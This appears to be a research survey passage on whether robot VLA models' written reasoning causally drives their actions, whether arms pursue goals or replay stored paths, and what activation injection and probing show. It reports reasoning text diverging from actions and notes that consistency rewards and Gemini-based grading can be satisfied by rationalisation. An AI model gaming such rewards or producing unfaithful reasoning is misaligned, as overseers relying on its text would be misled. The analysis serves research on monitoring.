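In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting the text of DeepThinkVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 would improve their behaviour. They trained a separate model to detect when unfinished text was heading for an error and steer it towards correct wording. With Alpamayo 1.5, this reduced the collision rate on 300 difficult drives from 15.3% to 10.7%. With DeepThinkVLA, it raised the accuracy of statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69% to 90%, but task success stayed between 78% and 79%.

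The team then replaced DeepThinkVLA's text in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% of them with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 91% with the intended action reversed ("grasp" became "release"), 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. With 100 episodes, these differences could all be due to chance, and the test could have missed a true effect of up to about 10 percentage points. The edits altered the gripper's commands in 19% to 27% of the affected chunks, so the text had some influence, but the changes in commands had no clear relation to what the new words meant.

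Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with the fingers' movement during normal operation. When the model generated text about an upcoming grasp or release, the fingers moved accordingly in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15% and did not move noticeably in 76%. The 76% is weaker evidence of a mismatch between text and movement than it looks, because about four in five texts mentioned a grasp or release, and in many of those cases the arm may still have been on its way to the object. The opposite movements are stronger evidence, since they outnumber the matching ones.

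In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), Trinh, Azam and colleagues nevertheless found that meaning had a large effect in the same model. They used ten tasks that share one scene, so the robot could not tell from the image alone which task to do. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning text or both.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
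| Correct | Model's own, with wrong object names put in | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Text the model writes when given the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The robots in the last two rows had the same wrong instruction and the same starting positions, but the correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. The team had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 15 points of normal, but it fell 38 points short, so the instruction probably also influences the movement without passing through the text.

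The two studies are consistent if DeepThinkVLA uses its text mainly to choose which object to act on, and hardly at all to decide when to close its fingers. Trinh and colleagues' other tests support this. Wrong object names in the text lowered scores by 19 points on these ten tasks, but by only 3 to 6 points on three sets of tasks where the scene reveals more of the goal. However, Karnik and colleagues also altered object names and saw no drop, perhaps because of their choice of tasks and their milder edits. Evidence that a model's text reflects how it chooses an object does not show that the text also reflects how it controls its grip.

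### Asking for the action early

Another test leaves the words alone but cuts them short. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, developed a way to speed up embodied chain of thought by reusing text from earlier moments, and wanted to know whether the faster text was still faithful. They forced the model to output an action A_i after only i reasoning steps and compared it with the action A that followed the complete text:

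AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

This is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of action numbers. A large value means that the remaining steps changed the action, while a value near zero means that the action was already settled.

By this measure, Fast ECoT was about as faithful as the original method for most steps. When the model had to act before writing any reasoning, its action was already close to the final one. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because they built on OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

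ORION shows a weakness in this measure, which records how far the action moves but not whether it moves as the words imply. Text that only repeats the word "depicts" could therefore score as highly faithful. Half-finished text is also an unfamiliar input, which can disturb the action for reasons unrelated to its content. For both reasons, a low score is more informative than a high one.

### Text written after the action

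Duan and colleagues also built a version that acts on the latest stored reasoning while updating that reasoning in the background, which cut the delay per step from about 5 seconds to 0.7. It scored lower on their faithfulness measure, probably because the action and the text come from different moments. An overseer of such a robot has to know which text the robot used for an action, because the newest text on the screen may describe a bowl that has moved since the arm started moving.

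TacitVLA writes each ledger entry only after computing the movement. Overwriting the entry therefore cannot change that movement, so by the causal formula the text is never a faithful explanation of it.

Foutter and colleagues' verbal definition is broader than their formula. Text can reflect the process behind an action without being part of it, just as a log entry can be accurate without having caused the event it records. But the text can only reflect that process if the part of the model that writes it has access to what determined the movement. The backbone of π0.5 lacks this access because it has no information about which movement the noise led to. If it wrote "the arm is passing the glass on the left", the sentence would be a prediction from the image and instruction, which an observer could check by watching the arm.

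Researchers can check a stated reason by removing the cause the model gave and seeing whether the robot acts differently. Suppose a robot's arm moves left, and the model then writes, "I went left because the glass was in the way". If the arm still goes left after someone removes the glass, the explanation is a rationalisation. If the arm takes the direct path instead, the glass was a cause, and the explanation is correct, at least in this scene. The same check applies to explanations that researchers decode from a model's activations.

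Text written after a movement can still affect the next one if the model reads its earlier entries before moving again, as TacitVLA does on memory tasks. A researcher can test for this by overwriting an entry and checking whether the next movement changes.

### Using mismatches while the robot runs

Comparing a robot's written reasoning with its actions is useful even where nobody has shown that the text controls the action. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) hand-labelled 150 pairs of written reasoning and driving path from Alpamayo 1.5. They rejected a third of the texts, mostly for describing something that was not in the scene. Among the remaining 100, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign even though most mismatches were harmless.

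*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. In one example, the robot planned to pick up a can of soup but grasped the cream cheese. The paper used such mismatches to choose better movements for a simulated arm. This is a definition of consistency, since it ignores how the policy arrived at its actions. It suited this robot, whose written plans were all correct on familiar tasks and which failed mostly in carrying them out.

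Their method, SEAL, works in three steps:

1. The policy generates ten candidate movements for the current plan from different draws of noise.
2. A simulator predicts how the scene will look after each one.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

SEAL succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks and did up to 15% better than earlier methods on new combinations of known skills. When the team changed the background and camera angle, SEAL succeeded 45% of the time, 17 percentage points more than the next-best method. SEAL cannot help when all ten candidates are wrong, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object. Outside a simulator, the robot would also need a learned model of the world or a digital copy of its surroundings to predict outcomes.

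SEAL may also give the text a causal role that it previously lacked. If someone changed the plan from soup to butter, GPT-4o would accept different candidate movements, and the arm would go for the butter as long as one of those candidates did. The text would then influence the choice of movement even if the policy itself ignored it. But the plan would still explain only what the robot is trying to do, not why it takes a particular path to the can.

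### Rewarding agreement during training

Developers can also try to build the link between text and action into the model. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training examples in which each text belongs to one driving decision and mentions only the factors that motivated it, leaving out anything that becomes visible only later. These labels tie the text to the recorded driving, but they cannot guarantee that the trained model's path depends on the text.

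Foutter and colleagues looked for signs that a driving model's actions depend on its written reasoning. They used 200 driving samples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the team recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's. The path improved most reliably when the reasoning also improved, but it often improved when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

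This shows that a model's driving can improve without its written reasoning improving. It is weaker evidence that the model ignores its text, because training may have taught it to carry out the same words more skilfully. For example, a driver who turns right more smoothly after practice can still be following the instruction "turn right".

The team then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to reward consistent reasoning. Pinocchio is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It learned from 40,000 examples, some deliberately corrupted, that Google's Gemini had labeled. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases. The table shows Pinocchio's five checks and the percentage of outputs that passed each one on about 20,000 unseen drives in Germany. All three driving models had the same starting point but different rewards.

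| Check | Reward for path only | Reward for matching expert reasoning | Reward from Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description fits the image | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Justification fits the description | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Decisions fit the justification | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Path fits the decisions | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the justification | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

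The advertised gains of 4% and 18% are the differences in the last row, in percentage points. Pinocchio's advantage comes from the two checks that involve the path, but its path accuracy was about 4% worse than with the reward for path alone. Gemini also graded these final results, so a model that learned to exploit flaws in Gemini's grading would have scored well too.

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model recognised the hazard in its text and responded accordingly in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The difference is more convincing when only the paths are considered, at 31.8% for the Pinocchio-trained model and 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5.

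In the same figures, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to the hazard in about 21 scenes, but its text did so in only 12, and the two were consistent in five. So in at least nine scenes the car reacted to a hazard that its written reasoning did not reflect. This is what one would expect if the images also influence the path without going through the text.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, replacing the text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as the older Alpamayo R1. They credit consistency training, the reinforcement learning used to align version 1.5's text with its actions. However, version 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and learned from more data, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the larger effect.

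A model can earn a consistency reward by learning to do what it writes, or by learning to write a better description of what it was going to do anyway. Pinocchio gives both the same score. DeepThinkVLA shows that the second is a real risk. Its developers also trained it to connect text and action, but its fingers still moved against its stated intention more often than with it.

Foutter and colleagues tried a reward that targets causation more directly, by swapping in reasoning from other examples during training. The resulting model passed all five checks in 43.9% of cases, barely more than the 43.4% for the model rewarded only for its path. Either the swaps failed to make the path depend on the text, or they succeeded but consistency scores do not detect it. Replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the reasoning of both models, and of the one trained with Pinocchio, would show which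 of them follow their own text.

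## Whether a robot pursues a goal or repeats a movement

If a robot writes no reasoning, or writes text that doesn't control its arm, an observer has to infer its goal from its behaviour. People usually infer each other's goals correctly this way. The inference is less reliable for a robot arm that learned from recordings, because the arm may have no goal. It may have learned only a path that ended at a bowl in every recording.

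### What counts as a goal

A policy's goal, defined by behaviour, is an outcome that it keeps bringing about when circumstances change, using different movements if necessary. For example, an arm has the goal of getting the black bowl onto the plate if the bowl ends up there whether it starts on the left or right side of the table, and also after somebody has pushed the plate back ten centimetres. If the arm succeeds only when everything is in its usual place, the bowl's arrival is a by-product of the movement.

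A claim that a robot pursues a goal needs to specify the range of conditions in which it holds. An arm may adjust its reach when the bowl is within ten centimetres of its usual spot but not when it is farther away. In that case, the arm pursues the goal only for small displacements.

An instruction is an input to the robot, not its goal, though people use "goal" for both. An arm told to put the bowl on the plate may reliably deliver whichever object is nearest. The training objective isn't the policy's goal either, since both imitation and reinforcement learning can produce a policy that works only in the scenes it was trained on. The main alternative to pursuing a goal is repeating a stored movement, a sequence of positions that the network reproduces when the scene looks familiar, even if the objects have moved.

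### Why watching is not enough

The bowl stood on the left in every recording. As long as it stays there, "go to the bowl" and "go left" predict the same movement, so a thousand more episodes would not show which one the robot is following.

LIBERO, the field's most popular benchmark, comes close to this situation. It has 130 simulated tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations recorded in almost the same layout. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with objects shifted too little for a person to notice. We would therefore expect a policy to score above 90% whether or not it looks for the bowl.

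Inverse reinforcement learning treats the same problem mathematically, by searching for a reward function that the observed behaviour maximises. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the large set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same total. For the arm, it includes both a reward for the bowl being on the plate and a reward for following the usual path. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones, but meeting this criterion is not evidence that a reward is the right one.

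Some of this ambiguity is harmless: doubling every reward, for example, leaves the order of preference unchanged. Experiments can remove much of the rest. An observer who sees optimal behaviour in enough different environments can rule out rewards under which the robot would have behaved differently. Moving the bowl is a small experiment of this kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that more environments cannot remove. It arises when the agent makes mistakes, as robots do. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, mistakes included:

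p(R) = π

An observer sees a robot's policy π and wants to infer its reward function R. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner outputs π whatever the reward.

Imagine that the arm puts the bowl on the plate in the familiar scene, but reaches for the old spot after someone moves the bowl. All of these descriptions fit:

| Goal | Planner |
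|---|---|
| Bowl on the plate | Competent, but bad at locating moved objects |
| Gripper follows the usual path | Competent |
| None | Produces this behaviour whatever the goal |
| Bowl kept off the plate | Bad at locating moved objects, and always picks the worst action for its goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the last row, though it looks absurd, can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. They measured a description's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the reversed description is about as short as the original. The descriptions with no goal, or with the goal of doing whatever the policy does, are close to the shortest possible, because a short program can build them from the policy.

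These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any description short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the sensible description of a human is longer than the empty ones. That argument depends on how complicated human biases are, so it applies less clearly to a robot arm.

An engineer who knows a robot arm's whole policy could predict its every movement and still be unable to deduce its goal. So an engineer who only needs to predict the next movement doesn't need to identify a goal.

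### Assumptions that settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that observation alone cannot supply the assumptions an observer needs about the reward or the planner. People judge each other's goals successfully because they share such assumptions.

The usual one is that the agent is roughly competent and errs at random. In a common version, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the agent:

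P(a) ∝ exp(value of a)

How strongly repeated errors suggest that an arm is repeating a path depends on whether the observer assumes the errors are independent or systematic. Suppose an arm that seeks the bowl would wrongly reach for the old spot one time in ten. If its errors are independent, the chance of it doing so five times in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so five such reaches make it far more likely that the arm is repeating a path. But if the errors are systematic, for instance because a camera has slipped, five identical errors are no more surprising than one.

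A second assumption limits the candidate goals to ones that somebody might care about, such as reaching an object, a place or a point along a path. The observer also needs scenes in which those goals require different movements.

The behavioural definition of a goal requires competence, so by that definition an arm that always aims for the bowl and always misses has no goal. Experimenters can reduce this problem by testing competence separately. If the arm can pick up a cup at the bowl's new position but reaches for the old one when told to fetch the bowl, clumsiness is unlikely to explain the error.

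### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues changed LIBERO's scenes in several ways, including the objects' starting positions. OpenVLA and π0 had scored above 90% on the standard tasks but scored zero when the objects started in different places. π0.5 scored 38% in its best group of tasks. When the researchers moved the objects by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 failed at about 0.4.

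A policy that looks for an object and fumbles it can have the same failure rate as one that never looks. The direction of the reach is more informative, and Zhou and colleagues describe arms that moved towards the remembered location. They also removed a bottle of salad dressing and then told a policy to put it in a basket. The arm reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed on nothing. When a can of alphabet soup stood there instead, the arm picked up the soup. These are individual examples rather than counts, but they fit a stored movement much better than a search for salad dressing.

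Later models have the same weakness. In *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), PatchWAM, a world-action model, succeeded in 98.4% of the original tasks but in 8.8% after the starting positions changed, so learning to predict video did not solve the problem. The VLA in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded 93% of the time when instructions were reworded but 18% when objects were moved.

Other tests have given better results. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a VLA trained on ordinary LIBERO data succeeded in 79% of 1,525 scenes with altered object layouts from LIBERO-Plus, without extra training. The difficulty of the change probably explains much of the gap. LIBERO-PRO's standard position test swaps certain pairs of objects, so the old path leads to the wrong object. After a milder change, the target may still be close enough for the old path to work. A claim that a policy handles moved objects is therefore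 hard to interpret without the distance and direction of the move.

Even an unaltered benchmark can show that a policy depends on the layout of objects. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that, on a single task, π0.5 failed in every one of a group of 25 consecutive starting layouts, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring groups. A policy that located the objects each time should not fail on a whole group unless its layouts were unusually hard. They probably were not, since another model, OpenVLA-OFT, solved 23 of the same 25.

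### Swapping the computation

Moving objects changes the policy's input. Bryce Grant, Xijia Zhao and Peng Wang, who wrote *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, changed the computation instead. Their method, activation injection, overwrites a network's activations with a recording from another episode. On π0.5 it works as follows:

1. The robot completes task A, and software records the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at every time step. Counting from zero, these are the last two of its 18 layers.
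2. The robot starts task B in a different scene, with cameras showing that scene.
3. At each time step, software replaces the live activations at all 50 action positions with those recorded at the same step of task A. The image and instruction tokens stay as they are.
4. The rest of the network finishes the computation, and the arm carries out the result.
5. The researchers compare the movement with normal runs of both tasks.

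For the comparison they treat each movement as a list of numbers and use the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

A positive Δ means the movement resembles task A more than the task in front of the robot. The override rate is the share of clear cases (Δ above 0.05 or below −0.05) that favour A. The reasoning is that an injected concept such as "pick up the cup" should lead the arm to the cup's position in the new scene, while an injected path should lead it to the cup's position in the old one.

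| Model | Episodes | Override rate, clear cases | Override rate, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

On π0.5, the arm almost always moved as in task A, and it completed the task in front of it in only 2.6% of episodes. Random activations of the same size disrupted the arm without directing it to either task, so the effect depended on what was recorded. Even when the researchers averaged live and recorded activations in equal parts, the arm followed task A in 34 of 35 episodes.

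The lower rates for other models are harder to interpret. Injections into SmolVLA's action expert overrode the task 78.6% of the time and injections into its backbone did so 25.6% of the time, for a combined rate of 52.1%. The software also replaced only part of each SmolVLA layer's output. The researchers attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two networks interleave, but the weaker intervention may explain some of it. GR00T N1.5's rate ranged from 85.6% on one group of tasks to 33.3% on another, and fell almost to zero under a measure based on the gripper's velocity.

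### A physical arm that released at the old spot

The team then trained π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, using 335 human demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary attempts. They recorded the arm putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, then injected each recording while the arm was instructed to do the other task. With the block recording, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. With the toy recording, it performed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without injection, it never performed the wrong task in 49 trials.

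Next, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its place in the recording and injected again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper there and opened it at the recorded release point. If a block of the wrong colour was in the gripper's way, the arm picked it up and stacked it smoothly.

The researchers interpret these results as a motor program tied to coordinates, which would explain why policies fail when objects move, but the experiments support a narrower conclusion. Layers 16 and 17 are at the very end of the network, so once they are overwritten, nothing is left that could respond to the new scene. The team confirmed this in simulation, where the output matched the recorded action exactly when they also reused the random noise from which the recorded movement had started. They reused the noise on the physical arm too, so the arm was in effect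 playing back a recording and would miss a moved object whether or not the policy normally looks for it.

When the UR10e ran without injection and received the recorded task's own instruction, it reached for the displaced object at its new position. By the behavioural definition, this policy pursued a goal, at least for reaching, even after the object was moved 10 to 15 centimetres. As the researchers say, the injected activations, rather than the policy, were tied to coordinates. Late in the action expert, the object is already represented as a set of positions, as one would expect in the last stage before the motors.

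The same objection weakens another of the team's conclusions, that training on more demonstrations does not make the policy depend less on coordinates. The team trained π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations and found complete override each time, in 54 of 54 episodes. But overwriting the last layers should produce the recorded movement however much data the policy had seen. The measure is also lenient, since 70% to 83% of episodes still counted as task A when the recorded steps were shuffled.

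A cleaner test would move the target object, inject activations from an early layer, and let the later layers run normally. If the arm then went to the object, the early activations would encode something like "this object". If it went to the old coordinates, the path would already be fixed at that stage.

### Where the network selects the task

The team's experiments on the backbone come closer to this. In scenes that allowed several tasks, they replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, and π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then computed one fixed direction from the difference between the real instruction and the filler, and added it to the activations of the instruction tokens in layer 2 of the backbone. Success rose to 113 of 150, close to the 139 with the real instruction. Adding a random direction of the same size gave 6 successes, and adding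 a direction for another task gave 2.

After this edit, nearly all of the network can still process the images and work out a movement, which supports the view that the backbone selects the task and the action expert generates the movement. Related edits restored the task in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

Injection experiments on SmolVLA suggest the same division. The arm reached confidently for the wrong place when foreign activations were injected into the action expert, but mostly stalled until time ran out when they were injected into the backbone. The researchers propose using these symptoms to diagnose which component is at fault. The division isn't sharp, however. A probe, a small model trained to read a fact off activations, could identify π0.5's task from both components, with up to 76% accuracy from the backbone and up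 to 66% from the action expert.

A policy can select a task without having a goal. The direction in layer 2 may represent the goal of getting the bowl onto the plate, or it may select one of ten stored movements. The edits all took place in scenes where the policy already performed the task, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. Repeating them with the objects moved would show which is correct.

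### Whether broader training produces goals

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers adapted to a few dozen simulated tasks, each with a nearly fixed layout. Such training does not require a policy to locate the bowl. The physical test covered only one model and one pair of tasks. The researchers never shifted an entire simulated scene together, so their results don't show whether the recorded positions are relative to the room or to other objects.

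Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, tested whether more varied training changes the result. They cut each LIBERO demonstration into phases and assigned each phase to the object it acts on. Software then moved and rotated the objects at random and recomputed the gripper's path so that it kept the same position relative to the object:

new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

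If the bowl moves 20 centimetres to the right without turning, the part of the path where the robot grips it moves with it. A simulator discarded any new demonstration that failed, which left about 132,600 for training, and the rule "go left" no longer fitted them.

RageVLA's policy also receives a list of objects and their positions, which a separate network computes from the camera image. It averaged 55% on LIBERO-PRO's moved-object and changed-task tests, compared with at most 11% for six earlier VLAs. Part of that lead exists because the models received different instructions. On the changed-task tests, π0.5 scored 1% on the public leaderboard but 26% in a re-evaluation with matching instructions, compared with 52% for RageVLA.

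RageVLA still succeeded in 86.5% of 200 episodes when the target was 28 centimetres from its usual place. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images correct, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The arm evidently acts on the listed positions rather than replaying a path. Within this simulator, getting the object into the basket meets the definition of a goal, even when the target is far from its usual place.

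Varied data and an explicit list of positions both contributed, but the experiment doesn't show how much each did. A version with an action network about three times larger scored only one point more overall, which suggests that the network's size was not what limited performance. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary the objects' colours and textures during training, and the policy did worst on one of the tests that altered appearance. The policy still reached the outcome under the kinds of change included in training, but did so less reliably under others.

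Robots can also be trained by rewarding outcomes. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained policy as little as one demonstration of a new task, after which it succeeded in under 5% of attempts in some cases. The robot then practised on its own. It lost a point for every step until the task was done, and a small added network learned to correct its movements. Its success rate rose substantially in simulation, and a real two-armed robot improved after about six hours.

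A reward like this depends on the outcome, not on any recorded path. But if every practice attempt starts from the same layout, a policy that repeats one successful path earns full reward. Practice from nearby starting positions made the behaviour reliable around those positions, and Kowshik and colleagues widened this range by gradually spreading the positions out, without further demonstrations. Situations that required a new way of handling the object remained difficult.

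### Intentions and misaligned goals

A speaker can reasonably say that an arm "intends" to put the bowl on the plate if they can name the changes under which it still does so. RageVLA still succeeds when the target is moved 28 centimetres. OpenVLA with standard LIBERO training tolerates hardly any movement of the object, so "intends" suggests a flexibility that the policy lacks. Smooth motion is not evidence either way, since the UR10e stacked the wrong blocks smoothly during playback.

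A policy has a misaligned goal if it keeps bringing about an unwanted outcome even when the situation changes. "Fetch the soup" is the wrong description of what the arm was doing when it picked up soup after being told to fetch salad dressing, because the same kind of policy closed its gripper on air when the spot it reached for was empty. It would be evidence of a misaligned goal if an arm went for the soup wherever it was placed on the table while its instruction named the dressing.

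The difference matters for safety. An arm that repeats a movement will close its gripper at the usual spot even if a person's hand is there, but a barrier may be enough to stop it. An arm that pursues an outcome may find a way around the barrier. More varied training makes robots better at their tasks by moving them from repeating movements towards pursuing outcomes, but it also makes a robot with a wrongly selected goal harder to contain.

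## Information a robot holds but does not act on

Suppose someone changes the instruction from "put the black bowl on the plate" to "put the cup on the plate" and leaves the table exactly as it was. An engineer could then make three different claims about the word "cup":

- The word is *readable* if the engineer can recover it from the network's activations.
- The output is *sensitive* to the word if changing it alters the movement in any way.
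- The word *decides* the behaviour if changing it sends the arm to the cup.

The activations may differ between the two instructions, and the arm's path may shift by a centimetre, while the arm still picks up the bowl because the new word doesn't affect which object the gripper closes on. Researchers usually use probes to show that the activations differ, and it is easy to mistake this for evidence that the word determines which object the robot picks up.

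### How a probe is trained

For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher runs the robot, records h at each moment along with the true answer from the simulator, and adjusts w and b until the probe's answers match. The robot's own network stays frozen. The researcher then tests the probe on whole episodes that it has not seen, because neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical and would make the test too easy.

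Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) made early use of this method on a robot model in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture*. They trained probes on all 33 sets of activations in OpenVLA's language model, recorded while a simulated arm moved a black bowl to a plate. The probes read relations between objects (the bowl is on the plate) and states of the action (the bowl is grasped, the arm should move towards the plate). Accuracy was above 90% at most layers. The team sent the readings to a symbolic program for live monitoring, which could in principle flag contradictions such as a bowl being both on the plate and in the drawer.

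The team acknowledged that the task was easier than the accuracy suggests. Only the two black bowls changed position between tasks, and the destination was always the plate. The team dropped facts that were true in under 1% or over 99% of frames, but a probe that always outputs "no" is still 98% accurate on a fact that is true in 2% of frames. The recordings also included only successful episodes, but a monitor matters most when the robot is failing.

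### Control tests

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. The simplest is the accuracy of always guessing the same answer. Others are a probe trained on the raw input and a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed studies in which probes could extract a lot of information even from random networks.

Another danger is that the probe learns the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this, using probes that read parts of speech from a language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing in the language model corresponds to these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. They defined

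selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have done so mostly by memorising.

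*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike any real language task because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it. Belinkov added that the test suits facts about single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences. Most facts of interest in a robot concern whole scenes. One could adapt the test by giving each table layout a random label and testing the probe on new episodes with the same layouts. If the probe recovers those labels too, it may be recognising the layout and looking up where the bowl usually stands.

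Selectivity concerns only whether a property can be read from a network. It does not show that the network uses the property, because a network can encode things it has no use for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the network really encodes the property. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which probes could learn to read a property that never varied in the model's training data and so could not help with its task.

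This applies especially to the instruction, which is part of the robot's input. The word "cup" enters the network at the first layer, and nothing in training penalises the network for carrying it through to the last. We should therefore expect to find it there whether or not the arm ever reaches for a cup.

### A "world model" in OpenVLA

Good controls can still leave the interpretation open. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, asked whether the model has an internal picture of how the scene will change. They took the list of numbers e that represents the camera image, averaged over its patches, and trained probes to predict

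Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

which is the change in that list K steps later. Predicting the change is harder than predicting the future image, which mostly looks like the present one.

The best probes explained 9% to 18% of the variance one step ahead and 52% to 67% thirty steps ahead, depending on the group of tasks. They outperformed probes trained on the raw image numbers, and every probe tested lost its predictive power when the researchers shuffled the labels. So OpenVLA's layers make information about the coming change easier to read than it is in the input.

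It is less clear whether that amounts to a world model. Molinari and colleagues studied one fixed policy, so predicting what would happen next was nearly the same as predicting what the robot usually does at that point in the task. A world model should also predict what would happen if the arm did something else, and the probes never had to do that. The team did not change the activations to see whether the movement changed, so the results don't show that OpenVLA uses the prediction to choose its action.

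### Naming another object in the same scene

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of the third claim in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The new object was always visible and within reach, and in simulation it had also appeared in the training data.

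The tests covered two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, LingBot-VA and FastWAM. LingBot-VA predicts future frames while it runs, and FastWAM does so only in training. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the arm clearly reached for each object, and the percentage in which it completed the task with that object.

| Setting | Model | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
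|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The arms went for the wrong object without hesitation and usually delivered it, so clumsiness can't explain these results. Learning to predict video didn't help. Because the objects stayed where they were, we can't tell from this test whether the arm was looking for the ketchup or reaching for the ketchup's usual spot, but in either case the word "milk" did not determine where it went.

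Jiang and colleagues could still read the name of the requested object from the models' activations. They averaged the activations of the instruction tokens and trained linear probes on the averages. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in both VLAs, in simulation and on real-robot data. A monitor built on such a probe would show milk as the target even while the arm picked up the ketchup.

I would expect a probe on the bare words to do just as well, because the instructions differed only in the object's name.

 

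The probes were also about as accurate before the models were fine-tuned on these tasks as afterwards. The probe results rule out one explanation of the failure, that the network lost information about the word during processing, but they show little about how the network uses that information.

### Disturbed by words without following them

Language still affected what the robots did. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the scenes used for the object test. Replacing only the nouns with random ones left it at 96.6%. So the wrong words can make the robot worse at its usual task without making it switch to a different one.

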